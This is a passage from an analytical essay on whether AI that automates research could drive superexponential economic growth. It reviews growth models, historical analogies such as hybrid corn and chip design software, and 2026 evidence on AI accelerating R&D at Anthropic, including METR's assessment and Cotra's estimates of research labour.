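The result depends more on d than on r. If d is exactly 1, any positive r produces superexponential growth. But d would be lower if production also needed inputs that investment could not readily expand, such as land. If those inputs had an exponent of more than about a third, d would fall below 0.68 and growth would not keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu did not think physical limits on land or energy would matter soon, and considered regulation a more serious obstacle.

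The value of r is also uncertain. If Fort and colleagues are right that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimated, r is higher and the condition is easier to satisfy. However, whatever has weakened the link between patents and growth might also limit growth in an economy with digital researchers.

Erdil and Besiroglu gave a second argument that does not rely on research. They used an estimate of the human brain's computing power and the price of hardware to calculate that a digital worker might cost about $15,000 to build. If each were as productive as an average US worker, and the economy saved around 20% of its output, the number of workers could grow quickly enough to raise output by 30% a year. That meets their definition of "explosive growth", which is world output at least 30% above its highest previous annual level. But they hold technology constant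 here and d is 1, so growth is exponential, although very fast.

The investment loop assumes much more automation than the software loop does. Digital workers would have to replace people in most or all of the economy, including manual work, which requires robots. Assuming AI that can do nearly everything, Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth by the end of the century between a third and two thirds. They advised against high confidence either way, because the prediction applies growth models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

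### A network of research sectors

AI will probably take over some kinds of work long before others, and progress in one field often helps another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such cases by representing the economy as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

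The network contains two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, better AI software provides more AI labour for designing chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software. In the economic loop, AI raises output, which pays for more computing and research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the economic loop and suggests that it might relieve bottlenecks by financing data collection and computing power.

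Davidson and colleagues found that growth becomes superexponential when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they write that testing this requires knowing labour's share of national income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI performs.

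A simplified network shows how these quantities combine. Suppose total AI labour rises by 1%. In a sector where AI performs 10% of the tasks, this raises the sector's labour input by 0.1%. The sector's extra production or research then leads to more AI labour, through a route that depends on the sector. The weights in the table give the strength of each route. They use Jones's values of β for chips and for the whole economy, with λ set to 1, and assume workers receive 60% of income. The value for AI software is only a placeholder.

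| Sector | How it leads to more AI labour | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | Higher output buys more computers | 1 | 1 |
| General research | Better technology raises output, which buys more computers | r ÷ labour's share | 0.33 ÷ 0.6 = 0.55 |
| Chip research | Each computer does more work | r | 5 |
| AI software research | The same computing runs more AI workers | r | 1 |

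Growth becomes superexponential if the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector, multiplied by that sector's weight and added up across sectors, exceeds 1. An extra 1% of AI labour then eventually produces more than another 1%, so growth keeps accelerating.

The earlier results are special cases of this rule. If AI does all of the software research and nothing else, the total is the r of software research, which must exceed 1. If AI does all the work of producing goods and services but no research, the total is exactly 1 and growth is exponential, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument. Combining sectors makes the condition easier to meet. If AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, the other sectors contribute 5% of 6.55, or 0.33, so the r of software research only has to exceed about 0.67.

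The weights add up to 7.55, so if AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes superexponential once that share passes 1/7.55, or about 13%. The full model of Davidson and colleagues also has a threshold of 13%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in final production in their model, but only five times as much in the simplified version. In both models, hardware matters most because its returns to research have been unusually high.

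Growth also rises more and more steeply as AI approaches the 13% threshold, because each round of feedback sets off another. If each round returns half of what went into it, the total effect is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. If each returns nine tenths, the total is 10, and if each returns everything, the total has no limit. Davidson and colleagues calculated that AI would need to perform 8% of tasks, most of the way to the threshold, just to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

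Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, with values chosen to match trends in AI progress. When AI did all of the software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. But an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the point where output diverges, and for most of that time its growth could look ordinary.

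The 13% figure is low largely because of how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues used the Cobb–Douglas form, in which a given percentage increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, however much AI labour there already is. If AI performs 13% of research tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies the total research input by about 2.5. More AI labour would keep raising it, because in this model the 87% of tasks left to people never limit how far it can rise.

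If research tasks substitute for one another less easily than the Cobb–Douglas form assumes, automating a fixed share of them can raise research output only up to a limit. Tadepalli used an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, compared with 1 in the Cobb–Douglas form. At that elasticity, Tadepalli's formula implies that AI performing 13% of research tasks can raise research output by at most about 43%, even with unlimited computing power, so automating a fixed 13% of tasks could not sustain accelerating growth.

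Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but found that growth can still become superexponential if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. When there are bottlenecks, how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks therefore matters as much as the share it already performs.

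## Did earlier inventions that improved inventing speed up growth?

People improved the process of innovation many times before AI. Some of these improvements transformed a whole industry, but none set off growth that kept accelerating. Over thousands of years, however, the growth of population and output did accelerate, and economists disagree about whether this happened continuously or in a few jumps.

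### Hybrid corn

Until the 1930s most American farmers saved seed from their best ears of corn and planted it the next year. Breeders of hybrid corn instead self-pollinate plants for several generations to get uniform lines, then cross those lines. Some crosses yield much more than ordinary corn. Each hybrid does well only in certain soils and climates, but breeders can repeat the procedure for each region. The economist Zvi Griliches therefore called hybrid corn the "invention of a method of invention" (Evenson and Kislev 2005), almost the same words Whitehead had used.

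Even after the method was available, its benefits reached different regions at different times. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid seed in different states and districts, and found wide differences in when adoption began, how fast it grew and the level at which it stopped.

Average US corn yields stayed at around 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s. They passed 40 in the mid-1950s and have since risen by about 2 bushels a year, to around 180. This is a sharp break with the past, but the growth is linear, so the annual growth rate has fallen from nearly 5% in the 1950s to about 1% now. Breeding also explains only part of the rise, because farmers were using far more fertiliser, which Griliches attributed to its falling price.

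Evenson and Kislev treat plant breeding as a search, which helps explain why the percentage gains shrank. Suppose the yields of possible strains follow a bell curve. The best of 10 random strains will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of strains tested adds less than the one before. A new breeding method gives breeders a better set of strains to search, but the gains from searching it then shrink in the same way.

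### The research laboratory

In the 1870s German dye makers began employing chemists to invent full time, and American companies such as General Electric later did the same. Such laboratories can raise δ, the research productivity in Jones's equation, because specialists share equipment and learn from one another. They also raise L, the number of researchers, by turning research into a career.

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since before most of these laboratories existed, and their spread is hard to see in that trend. It may be visible in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Laboratories were spreading around 1930, but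 so were electric motors and cars.

Laboratories may have done more to prevent a slowdown than to cause an acceleration. Jones attributes part of US growth since 1950 to the rising share of people who work in research, and companies could hardly have employed so many researchers without laboratories.

### Computers that help design computers

Electronic design automation is the closest historical parallel to AI that improves AI. In 1970 and 1971, engineers drew the circuits of Intel's first microprocessor, with its 2,300 transistors, by hand. Today they describe what a chip should do in a specialised programming language, and software selects and arranges most of the components. No team could draw a modern chip with tens of billions of transistors by hand. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and people use the new computers "to make better design software", as an investor's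 blog post, *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), puts it.

Bloom and colleagues found that keeping transistor density growing at a steady rate took more and more researchers. Those researchers already had design software, which presumably reduced the number needed but did not improve quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. For a constant number of researchers to maintain the same growth rate, better tools would have had to raise their productivity by about a further 7% a year.

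Better tools had a similarly limited effect on computer science as a whole. According to *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, the industry had kept growing exponentially for a century by inventing ways around one barrier after another. Computing power was doubling every 18 months, but the field's scientific literature took five years to double.

In the simplified network model described earlier, chip research has a weight of 5, so automating a fifth of it would be enough to make growth superexponential. Software took over far more than a fifth of the tasks that chip designers did by hand in 1971, but growth did not accelerate. The comparison is imperfect because chip density also depends on manufacturing. But the most likely explanation is that the tasks still done by people became bottlenecks, which are not part of the model.

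### Why the gains faded

In Jones's equation, a single second-order innovation speeds up growth only temporarily, but it leaves technology permanently more advanced. If the innovation permanently multiplies δ by m, and the number of researchers follows the same path as before, technology ends up m^(1/β) times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Doubling research productivity makes technology 26% more advanced when β is 3, as in the earlier example, but only about 12% more advanced when β is 6, as for corn. When β is 0.2, as for chips, it makes technology 32 times as advanced.

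Exponential growth therefore needs a steady supply of either new researchers or new second-order innovations. Both were present in the past, and the data don't clearly separate their effects. Estimates of research productivity count the researchers but not the improvements in their tools, so the measured decline of 6.8% a year for chips already includes the help from better tools.

These inventions also fed back only weakly into the process of inventing. Better corn could not do the work of breeding new varieties, and a laboratory's discoveries helped staff the next laboratory only by earning money to pay for it. Design software contributed directly to its own improvement, but people still had to do much of the work in every round.

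### Superexponential growth in computing

Some long records show rising growth rates. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured in absolute terms and relative to cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the data points that set a new record and fitted a curve that follows dA/dt = kA^p, where p could take any value. In all six series p was above 1 by a statistically significant amount, so growth was superexponential.

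The dates at which the curves became infinite were too uncertain to be useful. A curve made of two exponentials, the second faster than the first, fitted about as well. It did slightly better in five of the six series on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to choose between the two kinds of curve. They look alike over the period of the data but imply very different futures, because the curve made of exponentials never becomes infinite.

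*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a large body of evidence that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term. This may be compatible with the findings on computing speed, because that series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. If each of these improved exponentially but faster than the one it replaced, the combined series would grow faster than exponentially. Accelerating growth in production could also explain the pattern without second-order innovation, since under Wright's rule it makes costs fall at an accelerating rate.

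### Superexponential growth in population

The best-known case of superexponential growth is the human population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted the same kind of equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best-fitting value of p was about 2, which makes the growth rate proportional to population. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

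The forecast held up well for a while. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was slightly ahead of the forecast. But the formula's figure of 2.7 billion people for 1960 implies about 17 billion for 2016, and the actual population that year was about 7.5 billion. World population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

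Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, extended the data back to one million BC and supplied an economic explanation:

1. A larger population contains more people who think of something new, and everyone can use what they find, so technology grows faster.
2. For most of history, better technology mainly fed more people. Population grew until income per person was back near subsistence.
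3. Population therefore grew at a rate proportional to its own size, which means that p is 2.

Kremer's main estimate of p was 2.03, and other ways of treating the data gave values from about 1.9 to 2.4. The average growth rate was 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from then to 1600. It reached about 2% in the 1960s.

This mechanism can work even when ideas get harder to find. Kremer suggested that land might account for as much as a third of production. In that case, doubling technology would let the same land support eight times as many people at the same income. If λ is 1 and β is 3, keeping technology growing at the same rate after it doubles also takes eight times as many researchers, so growth is exponential. With any smaller β, growth is superexponential. If land accounts for only a tenth of production, growth accelerates as long as β is below 10.

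Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no influence on technology, the four surviving regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. The result is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, including the plants and animals people could domesticate.

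### Superexponential growth in world output

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman examined world output, which rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). He added random shocks to the equation so that one lucky or unlucky century could affect all later ones. His best estimate of p was 1.55, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output became infinite by 2047.

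Roodman then fitted the equation only to data from before each date and checked how well it forecast that date. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the work, he reports that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the four most recent figures, from 1990 onwards, were unusually low. If the equation were right, high and low surprises would not come in runs like this. Growth accelerated more suddenly in the nineteenth century than the equation predicts, and recently it has been steadier.

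On a smooth curve with p at 1.55 that becomes infinite in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged less than 4% a year since 2000.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. People in richer countries now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to extra people as it did in Kremer's model. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why world growth accelerated over 10,000 years, yet growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. Growth could accelerate while output produced more people and people produced more ideas, but the same models no longer predicted acceleration once extra output stopped raising population.

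Productivity may not be growing exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tests whether productivity grows by constant amounts or constant percentages across countries and periods, and finds strong evidence for constant amounts. If this is right, recent second-order innovations have not been enough to keep productivity growing at a fixed percentage rate, let alone a rising one.

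### Continuous acceleration or separate eras?

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world output as the sum of several exponentials, each growing much faster than the last and eventually overtaking it. He proposed this as an alternative to continuous acceleration.

| Main source of growth | Doubling time | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
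| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But it would be expected to fit better because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson preferred a version with three eras and a gradual transition to industry.

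Second-order innovation may have caused the last of these jumps. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He cautiously suggested that the industrial era might be based on a new way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. If he is right, a better process of innovation moved the economy from one exponential growth rate to a much faster one, after a delay of more than a century.

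Growth could accelerate again even if it has come in separate eras. Hanson extrapolated from past jumps in the growth rate and estimated that another might come within a century and cut the economy's doubling time to weeks. He had only two or three jumps to go on, so his estimate is little more than a guess.

The ancient data are too poor to decide between the two readings. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), there are very few independent sources, and the standard output series relies heavily on one 1978 book of population estimates for the period before 1500. Roodman cites error ranges of ±25% for population in 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. He had to assume that income per person was $400 in 10,000 BC and fill most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that it rose with population, so his early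 output figures are based largely on population estimates.

Some conclusions hold despite these problems. When Roodman shifted the whole series up or down in line with the error ranges, p stayed between 1.49 and 1.62. Kremer pointed out that random errors would tend to hide a link between population and its growth, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth after it look too fast. An error shared by all the sources would be more serious.

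In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, the case where p is 2. Roodman replied that any p above 1 still leads to infinite output in finite time, but he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past. There is little serious doubt that growth rates rose enormously between the Stone Age and the twentieth century, but it is uncertain how smoothly they rose.

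### From partial to complete automation

Hybrid corn, laboratories and design software all left people with essential work to do, so the number of people available still limited the pace of innovation. These cases are reasonable evidence that automating part of research, even a large part, need not make growth accelerate for long. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do all of the research.

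The population record is a closer analogy to complete automation because it covers a period when progress produced more researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the models that explain steady growth since 1880 also predict superexponential growth if rising output again increases the population. AI workers could restore that link, and copying software takes far less time than raising a child.

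But the historical loop was stronger than the software loop. In Kremer's model, if land accounts for a third of production, doubling the level of technology eventually led to eight times as many potential inventors. Doubling the efficiency of AI software on fixed hardware provides only twice as many AI researchers. With λ at 1, the historical loop accelerates whenever β is below 3, but the software loop accelerates only when β is below 1. So if β is between 1 and 3, growth could have accelerated for ten thousand years of human history, even though AI software improving itself on fixed hardware would slow down.

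## How much of the work of innovation does AI do now, and has progress sped up?

If automating part of research speeds it up only until the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, AI's effect on the pace of research depends heavily on which tasks it can do. A research project has five broad steps: choosing a question, thinking of ways to answer it, building what the test requires, running the experiments, and judging what the results are worth. In late 2026, AI does most of the building and much of the experimenting, and it comes up with useful ideas when they can be scored quickly. People still choose most of the questions, and AI is unreliable at judging research.

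### Building and experimenting

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a new AI model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in April 2026 that AI was speeding up engineering more than it was improving research judgement.

AI systems have reached or come close to the limit of what some tests of engineering skill can measure. On a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce published results, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model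 from the spring of 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

Faster implementation also changes which experiments people run. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*) reported that AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in mid-2026, but developers still checked the code line by line because the AI too often invented something that did not work.

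### Ideas that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, comes close to Pueyo's example of evolutionary search (Novikov and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the first program, and the system builds on the versions that score best.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software and hardware it uses for AI. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications that made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip and improved job scheduling in Google's data centres enough to recover about 0.7% of the company's computing power. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Gemini helped to speed up its own training, though only slightly.

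Alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as its developers intend, is usually less well defined than code optimisation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents at Anthropic to work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can now do more than carry out other people's ideas, at least when the failure has already been identified and can be measured.

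One example outside AI is in mathematics, where Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

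In each of these cases, people had set the problem, and a computer could measure or check much of what the AI produced. With such a check, AI can make thousands of poor attempts without anyone having to read them. Much research can't be checked this way. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth a month's work.

### Choosing questions and judging results

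Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that AI still depended on people in two ways. People decided which part of the code to improve, because models could not break a goal as broad as "develop a superintelligence" into sensible smaller goals. AI was also not good enough at evaluating its own results. Yang considered this the main gap, because a system that can't tell a good change from a bad one may stop improving after the first round.

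*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement directly by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and comparing their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about once in 25 attempts, so its score is only just distinguishable from luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The test is small, and the human figure shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better, but there is no sign that judgement has improved along with coding.

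AI also falls short in general office work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group sets for employees.

### Anthropic's estimate of 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this share as one of three measures that companies could publish, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

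The method had several stages, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, of which 378 were at the finest level of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
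4. A separate copy of Claude rated each on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely on its own.

At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise, which is roughly what "led" means here. No task reached AL5. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work.

The rise since February is probably real, because it is too large to come from small changes in the ratings. The level is less certain because Claude was rating Claude, and a model that judges research poorly may also misjudge who did the difficult part. A share of tasks can also differ greatly from a share of the value. If Claude led every routine task and people kept the few decisions that determine whether a training run succeeds, the index could be high while progress still depended almost entirely on people.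 The 26% also can't simply replace the share of automated tasks in the network model of Davidson and colleagues, where growth became superexponential at 13%. That share covered the whole economy, and in the model, AI performed its tasks without help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether better models are arriving sooner, which a count of automated tasks doesn't show.

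METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for models Anthropic had not released, but METR did not ask to try those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

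METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Across METR's alternative analyses, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

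When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster.

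The best models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, so differences in the index increasingly depend on a small number of very hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published two weeks after the assessment, likewise concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The tasks in the index also have clear answers, so the pace of progress on them might double while the kind of judgement that *TASTE* tests changes much less.

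After weighing the index alongside the other evidence it had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the forecasting group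 AI Futures Project, also uses 1.7.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees disagreed on the answer. One of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mainly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential details that might speed up other developers. The redactions covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that much of this evidence had several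 plausible interpretations.

There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed a possible conflict of interest, which was that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast. On the other hand, METR needs companies' goodwill to do such work again, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its access. Anthropic also withdrew permission for a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

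In an August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI, as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

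### Cotra's estimate of research labour

AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than it sped up progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to estimate how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that a doubling of overall progress implies something like a tenfold speed-up of research labour. The argument has three steps:

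1. **From overall progress to software.** Researchers improve only the software part of effective compute. If the other part, training compute, keeps growing at its old rate, software has to more than double its pace for the total to double. If the two used to contribute equally, software must improve 3 times as fast. If software contributed two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and its causes.
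2. **From software to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental computing matter about equally and combine in the Cobb–Douglas form. Progress in software then rises with the square root of labour, so λ is 0.5. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 2² to 3² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Because ideas get harder to find, the help from AI must keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raised the estimate to about 10.

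The third step can make a large difference. Suppose that maintaining the old pace of software improvement took twice as much labour every two years, because ideas were getting harder to find, and that hiring supplied it. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, the labour required doubles every 9.6 months, while hiring still doubles the staff only every two years. A year later, AI that initially sped up labour 6.25 times (2.5²) would have to speed it up about 10.5 times to maintain the new pace. If the labour required at the old pace had instead doubled every year, and hiring had kept up, the figure would be nearly 18.

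"Tenfold" here means ten times the speed, as if each researcher had ten working days in every actual day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would partly repeat one another's work. Cotra doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

### How far can the tenfold figure be trusted?

Cotra called the number very uncertain, and it shifts a lot with small changes in the inputs. The table repeats the first two steps for several sizes of acceleration, assuming that software and training compute previously contributed equally. The top and bottom rows use the figures METR said would not surprise it.

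| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of software progress | Labour speed-up if λ = 0.4 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 25 | 15 |

The answers range from about 2 to more than 50. The figure of 1.7, with only 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI, gives an answer of 5.8 using Cotra's value of λ, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

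Other analysts convert labour speed-ups into overall progress differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fivefold labour speed-up, and cited a figure of about eightfold from the AI Futures Project's model. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was yet making Anthropic's staff even four times as fast.

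The calculation assumes that if AECI improves twice as fast, the growth rate of effective compute has doubled. That would be true if each point on the index always stood for the same percentage increase in effective compute. But AECI is built from benchmark results, and nobody designed it to have that property. If recent training methods happen to raise scores most on the newest benchmarks, AECI could speed up more than effective compute did.

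The Cobb–Douglas form may be an even weaker assumption, as in the network model. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than it implies, doubling progress would take more than a tenfold speed-up, or might be impossible through labour alone. It would then be more reasonable to doubt that labour caused the acceleration than to believe in an enormous speed-up. Cotra's argument infers a cause from its result, so anything else that made software improve faster, such as a new training method or more compute for experiments, would reduce the labour needed to explain the acceleration. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but that is different from the compute available for experiments.

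Cotra found support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls, which people answered with emoji, as very loose evidence. In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people can still easily misjudge their own speed.

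More formal surveys have given lower numbers. METR (2026) found in a May 2026 survey that the median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work. It also listed reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

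Code output provides a separate check. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, the Cobb–Douglas form implies a labour speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. The true figure would be lower if AI writes longer programs than people do, or many programs that are of little use. It would be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis, and the speed-up has probably grown since the spring. Even so, it is hard to get from 2.8 to 10 in a few months without assuming that AI has become a great help with work other than coding. Together, these checks support a speed-up of several times better than they support a tenfold one.

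### A higher rate or a rising rate?

Cotra also extrapolated the speed-up and found that, if it compounds, superintelligence could follow within a year. But METR's headline figure only compares one period with another, so it can't show whether the growth rate keeps rising. If each point on the index stands for the same percentage improvement and the line steepens only once, growth is still exponential, but at a higher rate.

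At least three different patterns of progress could look similar in the first year. Suppose AI used to gain 15 points a year, and then gained 30.

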